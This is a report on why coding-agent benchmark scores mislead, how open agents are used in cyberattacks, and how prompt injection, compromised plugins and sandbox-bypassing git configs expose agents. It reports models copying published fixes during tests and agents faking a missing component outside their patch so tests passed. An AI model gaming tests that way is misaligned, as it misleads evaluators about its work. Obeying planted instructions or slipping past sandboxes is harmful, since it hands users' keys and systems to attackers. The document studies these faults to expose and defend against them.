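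## Why coding scores mislead and how benchmarks are repaired

The last two sections treated a passed task as a fixed bug. Strictly, a pass shows only that a patch satisfied one set of hidden tests. Those tests can be wrong, and the agent may have had the answer already. Four separate faults can make a score misleading, and the leap-year bug can illustrate all of them:

- **Tests that reject correct work.** The original developer fixed `is_leap` by adding a helper function named `is_century`, and the hidden tests call that helper. An agent that fixes the bug without it fails.
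- **Tests that accept incomplete work.** The only new test checks the year 1900. A patch that corrects 1900 and leaves 1800 wrong passes.
- **Contamination.** The model saw the bug report and its fix in training and reproduces the fix from memory.
- **Shortcuts.** The agent finds the finished fix online during the test and copies it, or changes something outside its patch that affects the grade.

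Overly strict tests lower scores and the other three faults raise them, so a total can look reasonable even when many individual grades are wrong.

### Tests that demand more than the issue

The task pylint-4551 in SWE-bench Verified is a real case of the `is_century` problem. Pylint checks Python code and comes with pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds, and wanted the diagram to show that a variable declared as text was a string.

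The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name even though that name appears nowhere in the issue. An agent can make pyreverse read type hints correctly with a differently named function, but when the grading software loads the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error. The patch then scores zero before any test in that file has checked a diagram. The task got through even though SWE-bench's creators had tried to remove tasks that depended on unguessable names and three developers had screened each task for Verified.

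OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audits 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The review found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required one particular implementation, as in pylint-4551. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the task description left out. For example, the pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three issues, but the agent is given the description of only one. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

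The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard tasks that OpenAI audited. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. Epoch AI's SWE-bench page gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels Verified "Flawed". Because OpenAI started from tasks that o3 failed, it was also likely to find tests that reject correct solutions and miss tests that accept wrong ones.

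OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. If so, scores should have stopped rising at about 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0%, which means it failed only 20 tasks and passed at least 62 of the 82 flawed ones. Perhaps OpenAI overstated the difficulty, or newer models are better at predicting what a project's developers would have done. The models may also have memorized the answers.

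### What the models remembered

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly which version of Django introduced it.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task text. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini, given only a task's identifier, recited the task's description and its fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 knew the answers and could have given them away, so another model checked the strongest examples for hints. These examples prove that the models had seen some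 of the tasks, but don't show how much this raised their scores.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the code in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* to estimate how much familiarity with it raises scores. They reworded each issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote the part near the bug. The program still behaved the same way and had the same bug. A model that relied on familiar names and layouts should score lower on the disguised version.

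| Model (in mini-SWE-agent) | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on 300 tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's score fell the most, by 14.4 points, partly because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other models, the new names caused most of the drop, and rewording the issue made little difference. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

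The new names might simply be harder to understand. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, could become `LedgerSuite`, which is much less descriptive. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 19 of them with or without the disguise. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the same proportional fall as on Verified would have been just four or five tasks, and chance could hide a loss of that size.

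Familiarity with a project is also different from recall of an answer. A model familiar with Django will be more useful to people who work on Django, but that advantage disappears when a company runs the model on its own unpublished code, as many buyers will.

### Weak tests and copied fixes

In February, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark made by the data company Scale AI. By July, it had audited that benchmark too. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each task inside its codebase, and a researcher made the final decision on whether it was broken. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each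 of the 286 tasks, and their reviews marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound. A model that scored 80.3% passed 587, so at least 56 of its passes came from broken tasks. Some of these tasks were probably too easy to pass, since people named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the pipeline's 4.1%.

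Dan and colleagues describe such a task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The agent has to add a cache, but the hidden tests cover only error handling, so a cache that stores nothing passes.

Weak tests affect Verified as well. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 7.8% of passing patches failed other tests that the projects' developers had written, and 29.6% behaved differently from the original fix, though that doesn't necessarily make them wrong.

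Shortcuts can be harder to spot because a copied patch may be correct. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The 114 it failed make up about 16% of the benchmark, though ordinary variation between runs may explain some of those failures. Its success on the other 237 suggests that it often copied answers it could have worked out itself.

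Blocking network access did not end the problem. In a few runs, agents that couldn't download a software component made a fake one outside their patch. The tests passed in the agents' sandboxes but failed when the researchers applied the patches to a clean copy of the project.

OpenAI has a conflict of interest in both audits, because its models compete on the benchmarks it judged. It used its own model's failures to choose the tasks for the February audit. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI also published its overall findings without its verdicts on individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't check those verdicts. Still, the July audit contradicted advice OpenAI had given five months earlier. Scale AI made the benchmark, so it had the opposite interest, yet its researchers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Many of those repairs concerned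 the grading software, but they make it hard to believe that OpenAI invented the problem.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

Even a fair test checks only what the code does, while a maintainer also has to keep the code working and update it later. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches.

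Maintainers disagree with one another, and standards change. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A rate of 34%, for example, became 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before it.

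Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem, which the tests should have caught. The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue. OpenAI's 59.4% comes from tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up, so the two results need not conflict.

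METR's result doesn't estimate what current agents can do, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agents couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The maintainers judged only the finished patch. They didn't assess whether the agent had acted safely while writing it, and coding leaderboards don't score this either.

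Acceptance rates in everyday use are also lower than benchmark scores. Gorinova and colleagues at Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, cite a study of 456,000 pull requests written by agents. Projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them. Poor quality doesn't fully explain the gap, because the pull requests included all kinds of work and a project may decline a sound change if it doesn't want the feature.

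### Cleaning up the tasks

SWE-Bench Pro V2, the task set used in one of the harness experiments above, is the most thorough attempt to repair an existing benchmark. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks, dropped 89 and left the other 251 unchanged apart from general improvements to the grading software. Of the 480 tasks they repaired or dropped, 247 had faults in the grading software or the containers, and another 141 had tests that required something the instructions had not mentioned.

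One of the 141 tasks came from vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws. The instructions told the agent to name an application after its folder if the real name was unreadable. Agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The researchers added a phrase saying to remove the ".app" ending, and five systems then solved the task, which none had solved before.

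Under their repair rules, the instructions had to state any behaviour that the tests checked, but not how to program it, and no one could loosen a test to suit the instructions. If the test was at fault, they nearly always dropped the task. After each edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its fix wrote a solution from the new instructions, and they kept the edit only if that solution passed.

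V2 also tightens the test conditions. While the agent works, its sandbox can connect only to the model. The project's history no longer contains the fix, and final grading runs on a clean copy of the project.

Repairing the benchmark took a lot of skilled labour. In the last round of checks, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks, or about two hours per task. The repairs also removed most of the benchmark's difficulty. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the tasks and fails only four, so the full set can no longer be used to rank the best systems. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, the systems' scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but a single task changes a score by about two percentage points.

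Contamination remains a problem because the projects and their fixes were public before developers trained the models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules stop an agent from looking up a fix but not from remembering it from training. The 99.4% result is good evidence that the tasks are now solvable and fairly graded, but much weaker evidence of how the same agent would do on code it has never seen.

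### Fresh tasks

SWE-rebench, described earlier as a source of training tasks, also has a leaderboard. To flag possible contamination, Badertdinov and colleagues mark any result that includes issues from before the model's release. By June 2026, the leaderboard had 860 Python tasks in monthly sets (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). Like SWE-rebench, SWE-bench-Live keeps collecting new issues.

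The March 2025 version of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.7% on Verified, compared with 35.2% for the December 2024 version. On new tasks from March and April 2025, the two versions scored about the same, 21.3% and 21.9%. Contamination would explain why the improvement disappeared, though the newer version may also have become better at the kind of bug that Verified contains. The overall drop from Verified to the new tasks is weaker evidence of contamination, because people had filtered Verified for clarity and the new tasks were probably harder.

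Fresh tasks are checked less thoroughly. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that some of their automatically assembled tasks may be too vague to solve. The monthly sets are also small. On the 110 tasks from March 2026 that Chen and colleagues used, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. And the tasks don't stay fresh, because the next generation of models can train on them.

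### Private and partly private tasks

Code that has never been public avoids most of these problems, because models can't have memorised it from the public internet and there is no published fix to copy. Specific Labs licensed real companies' codebases for its benchmark, which includes work on billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the best of eight combinations of model and harness, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8% of the tasks.

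The benchmark has only ten tasks, however. Each combination made 80 scored attempts on average, and the standard error of the top score is between 5 and 15 points, depending on how similar repeated attempts at the same task are. Outsiders can't check whether the tests are fair. The code isn't completely secret either, because testing a closed model means sending parts of the code to the model's vendor.

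*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) is a compromise between a public and a private benchmark. It contains 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects, with new solutions that were never part of those projects. Pigott released 24 tasks with their graders and withheld the other 76. For nearly half of the 100 tasks, the grader also had to correctly classify a set of trial patches, including lazy ones and ones designed to fool it. This checks for both weak and unfair grading. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%.

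Outsiders can infer only a little about the other 76 tasks from the 24 public ones. If ten of the 100 tasks were faulty and Pigott had chosen the public ones at random, the chance that all ten were hidden would be about 5%. Finding no faults in the public tasks would therefore not quite rule out ten faulty hidden ones.

Another repair addresses only tests that reject correct work. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an AI agent follows instructions from human experts to write tests that fit each submitted solution. A solution to pylint-4551 could then use any function name. But the grade depends partly on a model's judgement, and two solutions to the same task may be graded with different tests.

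### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail" as a rule for all benchmarks, public or private. A published score would come with a record of how people checked the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated requirements the tests impose, what the benchmark's owner did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the owner would report a separate score for them.

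The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks, which now appear in product announcements. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, but it gave no results for competitors' models and didn't describe what the test contained. Ganhotra gives similar examples from Anthropic and Cursor.

Published records can expose errors that no one suspected. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited two public leaderboards, including Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, using only the files that their owners had released. On a customer-service test, the software had graded only about half of a general-purpose agent's conversations and counted the rest as failures, which made the agent appear to trail a specialised one by 13 points. Grading the rest closed the gap. Within five weeks, the Princeton team confirmed the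 three errors that concerned its leaderboard.

An audit trail is useful mainly because it contains specific statements, such as how many tasks the reviewers rejected and why, which are easier to challenge than a bare score. It doesn't repair a benchmark by itself, and the owner of a private benchmark could write a misleading one.

### Public checking or secrecy

| Approach | Faulty tests | Contamination | Shortcuts | Main cost |
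|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired public tasks (SWE-Bench Pro V2) | Fixed or removed where found | Remains | Mostly blocked | Expert labour; top scores near 100% |
| Fresh public tasks (SWE-rebench) | Less human checking | Low until newer models train on the tasks | Need separate controls | Constant collection; small monthly sets |
| Private company code (Real-SWE) | Outsiders can't check | Unlikely | No public fix to copy | Licences; very few tasks |
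| Partly released tasks (ExpertCrowd-SWE) | Outsiders can check 24 of 100 | Unlikely for the other 76 | No public fix to copy for the 76 | Expert authors |

No approach in the table combines full public checking with lasting protection from leaks. Anyone can inspect a public task or train a model on it. A private task is safer from training, but users have to trust its owner about the quality of the tests. Serious faults in Verified went uncorrected for 18 months, despite the screening and even though the whole field could examine the benchmark. Faults in a private benchmark could easily last longer, which is a reason to be wary of relying on its owner's word.

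Delayed publication would ease the conflict. A benchmark's owner could keep the tasks private while they count towards a ranking, then release them with their tests and all the agents' patches when new tasks replace them. Outsiders could then check the old scores, and it would no longer matter if models trained on the old tasks. The owner would have to pay for a steady supply of new tasks, and corrections would come too late for anyone who had already chosen an agent because of a wrong score.

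The grading software can be public from the start, even if the tasks are secret. This would let outsiders find errors like the ungraded conversations without seeing any hidden tests. A company can also use public grading software to turn its own past bug fixes into a private benchmark. The company would know how good the tests were and wouldn't have to trust another firm's ranking, though it would need far more than ten tasks to tell apart two agents with similar scores.

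## What free distribution changes about misuse

A coding benchmark measures whether an agent can do a task, whatever the task is for. An agent that can search a codebase for the cause of a bug can also search it for a way to break in, and a criminal can download an open agent as easily as a student can. The concern about free distribution rests on four premises:

1. Anyone can obtain the agent.
2. Users can remove the safeguards in its code.
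3. Its developers can't recall the copies.
4. Nobody sees how people use them.

All four are roughly true of an open harness by itself, but how much they matter depends on which model it calls and where that model runs. Misuse here means harm that the user intends, not attacks on the user through the agent.

### Four combinations of harness and model

Open and commercial agents are both easy to access, since most people with a payment card can use a commercial one. The difference is that a commercial agent usually comes with an account, which the vendor can close.

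Users can remove safeguards from an open harness, but most of those safeguards, such as sandboxes and approval prompts, protect the user. A criminal attacking someone else's server can leave the prompts in place and approve the commands. The bigger obstacles to misuse are the model's trained refusals and the provider's checks on requests. Editing the harness removes neither if the model is closed. If the model is open-weight and runs on private hardware, no provider checks the requests, and the user can train the model further until it stops refusing.

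ARTEX's author could not undo its release. ARTEX is an open-source penetration-testing agent, which probes computer systems for weaknesses as an attacker would. It is not a coding agent, but it is also a harness that runs a language model, either open-weight or closed. Cox (2026) reports in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that the author withdrew ARTEX from GitHub in October after learning that criminals were using it. Other people had already copied it, and two who host copies told Cox that they would keep them online. One of them, who goes by Racem, argued that deleting a copy would remove "the maintained version and its fixes, not the capability".

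The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the public internet, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the author took the code down on 8 October. The withdrawal may have slowed ARTEX's spread but didn't stop it, and news coverage may have attracted new users. Many of the panels may belong to security researchers and professional testers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that in a smaller set of about 1,400 panels, at least a tenth were in use alongside other malicious tools.

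The developers of an open harness may see very little of what people do with it. OpenCode users connect to a model provider with a key, which works like a password. The project's co-founder Dax Raad said that keys used in the open-source app "never come to us", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026). Presumably the developers don't see the prompts either. The provider of a closed model sees them, and because a typical harness resends the history at every step, the provider receives a nearly complete record of the run.

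| Combination | Who can refuse a request | Who can see the use | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed harness, closed model | Harness vendor and model provider | Both | Both |
| Open harness, closed model | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |
| Closed harness, open-weight model on private hardware | Harness vendor, if the software checks requests | Harness vendor, if the software reports back | Harness vendor, if the software needs its server |
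| Open harness, open-weight model on private hardware | No one, once the user has trained away the model's refusals | No one | No one |

Releasing a harness as open source leaves the model provider's controls in place, while running an open-weight model privately removes them. Keeping only the harness closed does little to stop a determined attacker, who can switch to an open one. If an open-weight model runs on a rented server, the hosting company may be able to cut off the customer, but the customer can take the model elsewhere.

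A provider's controls can also fail if it doesn't know who is using its model. In October 2026, intruders broke into OpenCode Console, an online platform where some users store API keys. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) puts the share of affected users at 1.4%. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode*, says some users reported unauthorised charges of more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed the breach had exposed. No one can block a stolen copy of an open-weight model this way, but the two companies acted only after someone had run up the charges.

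### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm an open agent makes possible beyond what attackers could already do with closed agents, stolen access or ordinary hacking tools. If a criminal uses an open agent to break into a company but would have done the same with a closed one, the harm from that break-in doesn't count toward marginal risk. Estimating marginal risk therefore requires guessing what attackers would have done without the open agent.

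An agent can add to the risk without giving anyone a new ability. If an attacker tries N organisations and has the same chance p of breaking into each, then

expected break-ins = N × p

A tool that makes each attempt quicker can raise N and leave p unchanged. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes roughly this effect in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). CISA says ARTEX and similar tools let attackers work faster, against more organisations and by more routes, but don't change the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target.

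The Hacker News reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations in October and planted malware at nine of them, a success rate of less than 5%. At the same rate, a hypothetical group with time to attack only 20 organisations would expect about one success. A tool with no new techniques could therefore greatly increase the harm by letting a group attack more organisations.

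### What governments have reported

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as explaining that attackers were using widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer unauthorised access to models that attackers would otherwise have to use through a provider. Only one of the two routes to misuse that the NCSC describes therefore depends on open-weight models.

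The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also described the frameworks as fast, thorough and cheap to run on a large scale. For now they are noisy and so easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that later ones might be designed for stealth.

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), on 5 December. It dates the campaigns back to at least October and calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. (Under an executive order, the US government currently calls AI "super intelligence".) The targets included government and law enforcement agencies around the world. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026)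 notes that the FBI did not name the American agencies or announce any arrests.

CISA has confirmed "numerous" incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at critical infrastructure operators. Its spokesperson would not tell reporters how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). CISA's alert also doesn't distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones.

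These reports are good evidence that attackers use free AI tools and that the problem is widespread. They don't show how many attacks would have failed, or never happened, without those tools. They also mainly concern frameworks built for attack, such as ARTEX, while a general coding agent has only a shell, an editor and perhaps a browser. Applying the warnings to coding agents is an inference from their similar design, and only a few documented cases support it.

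### Attacks with named coding agents

The best-documented case involves OpenCode and Rhysida, a ransomware group. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and groups like Rhysida let affiliates carry out attacks with their software. The security company CloudSEK found a server that one affiliate had left open to the internet. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes how the affiliate used OpenCode to study targets, prepare tools and carry work over from one session to the next. A person chose the targets and approved sensitive actions, and the affiliate had instructed the agent not to test stolen passwords without permission. Requiring human approval helped the attacker control the agent but did not protect the victims.

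Most of the affiliate's attempts failed. One scan of hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for a known flaw produced no confirmed success. According to ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server*, every confirmed break-in relied on leaked passwords, default passwords or unpatched software. A competent attacker without AI could have exploited any of these. CloudSEK has high confidence that OpenCode was part of the operation, but it is unknown whether OpenCode led to more break-ins than the affiliate could have managed without it.

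A second OpenCode case is much less certain. The Russian news report *Ноутбук, ИИ-агент OpenCode и меньше шести минут* (Antipov, 2026) describes an attack on a large company that took less than six minutes. The attacker used a laptop and OpenCode, and a decoy stopped them. One news report can't support a general claim about how fast OpenCode makes attacks.

Attackers have used commercial agents in similar ways. According to The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026), the ransomware's operators used Cursor's closed agent after they already had passwords or another way in. Fadilpašić's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (2026) reports that an inexperienced attacker used the two tools to breach 14 companies in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle have refused the requests or closed the accounts,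 but they did not prevent the breaches. If the attacker used Codex CLI, this attack combined an open harness with a closed model.

The 14 breaches are strong evidence against the idea that serious misuse requires an open-weight model. But the number of known cases does not show that closed agents are more dangerous, because a provider can find misuse in its own records, while misuse of a privately run model may come to light only if the attacker is careless. CloudSEK learned about OpenCode's role from an unprotected server. Exposed systems also revealed that ransomware affiliates had used AI against an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). More careful attackers with local models are probably missing from the public record.

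### The case for leaving agents open

Defenders also need tools that can find weaknesses. Cox notes that security teams have used open-source attack tools for decades to test their own systems, even though criminals and state hackers use the same tools. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws more quickly than ever, and notes that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne was speaking about AI in general, so this is only indirect evidence for the value of open agents.

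A harness is easy to rebuild, since even one as small as mini-SWE-agent works well. A criminal group with its own ransomware could probably write something similar, or have a model write it. Banning the publication of harness code would therefore do little to stop such a group, and it would be a much greater obstacle to universities, small companies and outsiders who look for faults in agents.

Restricting capable models would have a different drawback, because a few vendors would decide who can use them for security work. A closed model that blocks requests for attack code may also block a company's requests for help testing its own server. Vendors can make exceptions for customers they have vetted, but small firms may not qualify. A company running an open-weight model doesn't need a vendor's permission. After the OpenCode Console breach, Сизов reported that companies without vetted access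 to less restricted models struggle to defend themselves against large AI-driven attacks.

### Why speed and convenience still matter

Even if the methods are old, opponents of unrestricted release can argue that free tools make attacks much worse. Jiwoo Jung, who hosts a copy of ARTEX, told Cox that agents do in hours what once took a skilled person days. In several attacks with ARTEX, a group linked to the Chinese state gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it, according to Microsoft figures reported by The Hacker News. A company that takes a day to respond to an alarm would be too late, even if its staff recognised every step.

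Speed also leaves users less time to install a fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Open-source projects often discuss or commit a fix before most users have installed it, so attackers can learn of the flaw while those users are still exposed. Madhavapeddy proposes faster patches and releases, which wouldn't require restricting agents.

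A finished harness can be useful to attackers even though it is easy to rebuild. The FBI traced malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August, about a month after its July release, so attackers evidently preferred a finished product to building their own. This is good evidence that ready-made attack frameworks matter, but weaker evidence about coding agents, because ARTEX creates a set of agents for different hacking tasks, whereas OpenCode mainly saves an attacker the work of building a general-purpose loop.

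Attackers and defenders also don't benefit equally from the same tool. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker can let an agent fail on hundreds of systems and profit from one success, while a defender's agent could shut down a working service with a single bad change. Martin reports that David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough. Patches also help only the organisations that install them, and unpatched software was one of the ways the Rhysida affiliate got in.

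Freely distributing a general coding harness appears to add little risk, because attackers have many substitutes and could build most of what it offers themselves. The risk is harder to dismiss for a finished attack framework or a highly capable open-weight model. Weights deserve the most caution because a large model costs far more to rebuild than a harness, and no provider can intervene when someone runs the model privately. Stolen and resold access to closed models reduces this difference, but providers can cut off that access when they discover it. Any restriction on weights, whoever was legally responsible for it, would work only for unreleased models.

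## Security flaws and unsafe actions in coding agents

A coding agent can also harm the person who runs it, either because an outsider takes control of it or because it does damage while trying to finish an ordinary task. In 2026, security researchers found flaws that let outsiders take control of both open and closed agents.

### Why coding agents are exposed

A coding agent reads text that strangers have written, such as bug reports, web pages and other people's code. It also has its user's access to the computer, often including saved passwords and keys, and it can run commands. An agent working on the leap-year bug reads a stranger's report and can run commands on the developer's laptop, which may hold the key for publishing new versions of the date library. An attacker who controlled the agent could use that key to send a harmful version to everyone who relies on the library.

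Reading hostile text, running commands and having access to keys are each less dangerous without the others. A program that reads hostile text but can't run commands or access any keys can do little more than give a bad answer. Most defences remove or limit at least one of these abilities.

Many companies also run agents automatically, for example on every new pull request, with nobody watching. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* describes tests of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their vendors' own GitHub repositories. The researchers ran code on vendor-managed machines, stole credentials and showed they could compromise software that other people install. The vendors shipped similar default settings, so customers with automated agents could have the same weakness.

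### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives the user's request, the project's files and the output of every command in one long prompt. A harness can label which parts are only data, but it can't guarantee that the model won't follow instructions in those parts. If it does, the agent uses its owner's access to do what the attacker wants.

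Developers train models to ignore instructions planted by attackers, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. If each hostile passage has an independent 1% chance of deceiving an agent, an attacker who plants 100 of them has a 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A more dependable remedy is to limit what a deceived agent can do, by keeping keys out of its sandbox, blocking network access and requiring a person's approval before it publishes anything.

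Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, describes a campaign against popular GitHub projects. One project used Claude Code to review pull requests, and the attacker replaced the project's instruction file for the agent with hostile instructions. Claude Code refused them within 82 seconds. According to Pillar Security, nothing else in the campaign stopped an attack while it was happening. One refusal is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the model would refuse such instructions.

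Later in the same campaign, the attacker published a malicious extension for the VS Code editor. It started the coding agents on the developer's computer with as few restrictions as possible and asked them to collect keys and cloud passwords. The agents included Codex, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Copilot. The attacker didn't need a flaw in any of them, because the extension could already run programs as the user.

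### Compromised extensions and packages

Many agents accept plugins, packaged instructions called skills, and connections to outside services. Someone other than the agent's developer usually maintains these extensions, and they often run with the same access as the agent. Even after a user reviews an extension, a later version may contain malicious code because its author has turned malicious or an attacker has taken over the author's account. Whoever added the code then has the user's access to files and company systems without having to break through any other defenses.

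The usual remedy is to pin an extension, which means installing only the exact version that someone reviewed. In September 2026, the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply other code, and the agent would still report the reviewed version. The victim didn't have to click or approve anything.

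The fix is to compare the downloaded plugin with the pinned version and stop if they differ. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), this takes one line of code. AIR argues that plugin marketplaces can't fully solve the problem because the check has to happen inside the agent. AIR sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from alarm about them. But OpenAI's public changelog includes a new check on plugin versions, which supports the basic finding.

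According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), the OpenCode flaw let a malicious outside service connected through MCP run code on a developer's Windows computer during sign-in. OpenCode didn't safely handle information the service sent, because it used an old release of another package. The package's maintainers had already fixed the fault in a newer release, and updating to that release removed the flaw from OpenCode.

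Pillar Security found this flaw too and proposed a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. That seems high, since the attack requires the developer to have added the service and then to start the sign-in. The flaw also didn't affect macOS or ordinary Linux computers. But an attacker can take over a trustworthy service after a developer adds it, so choosing services carefully is only a partial defence.

### Failed isolation and command checks

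An agent with a sandbox and an approval policy may still run a command that neither covers. A filter may fail to detect what a command will do, or the harness may run something itself before the user has approved anything. Either way, an attacker's code can read, change or delete whatever the user can.

SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the company Adversa AI examined 11 agents and that the command filters failed in all but one, Continue, whose filters blocked every test. Filters can only block harmful commands that their designers anticipated. A sandbox is a stronger remedy because it limits what any command can reach.

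A sandbox helps only if the command runs inside it. Agents routinely use Git, the program that records a project's history, to see which files have changed. Manifold Security found that settings stored in a project could make this check run an attacker's command. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company found eight such flaws in seven agents. The command ran outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Goose, one of the seven, it ran before the harness had contacted the model, so a better-trained model would not have prevented it.

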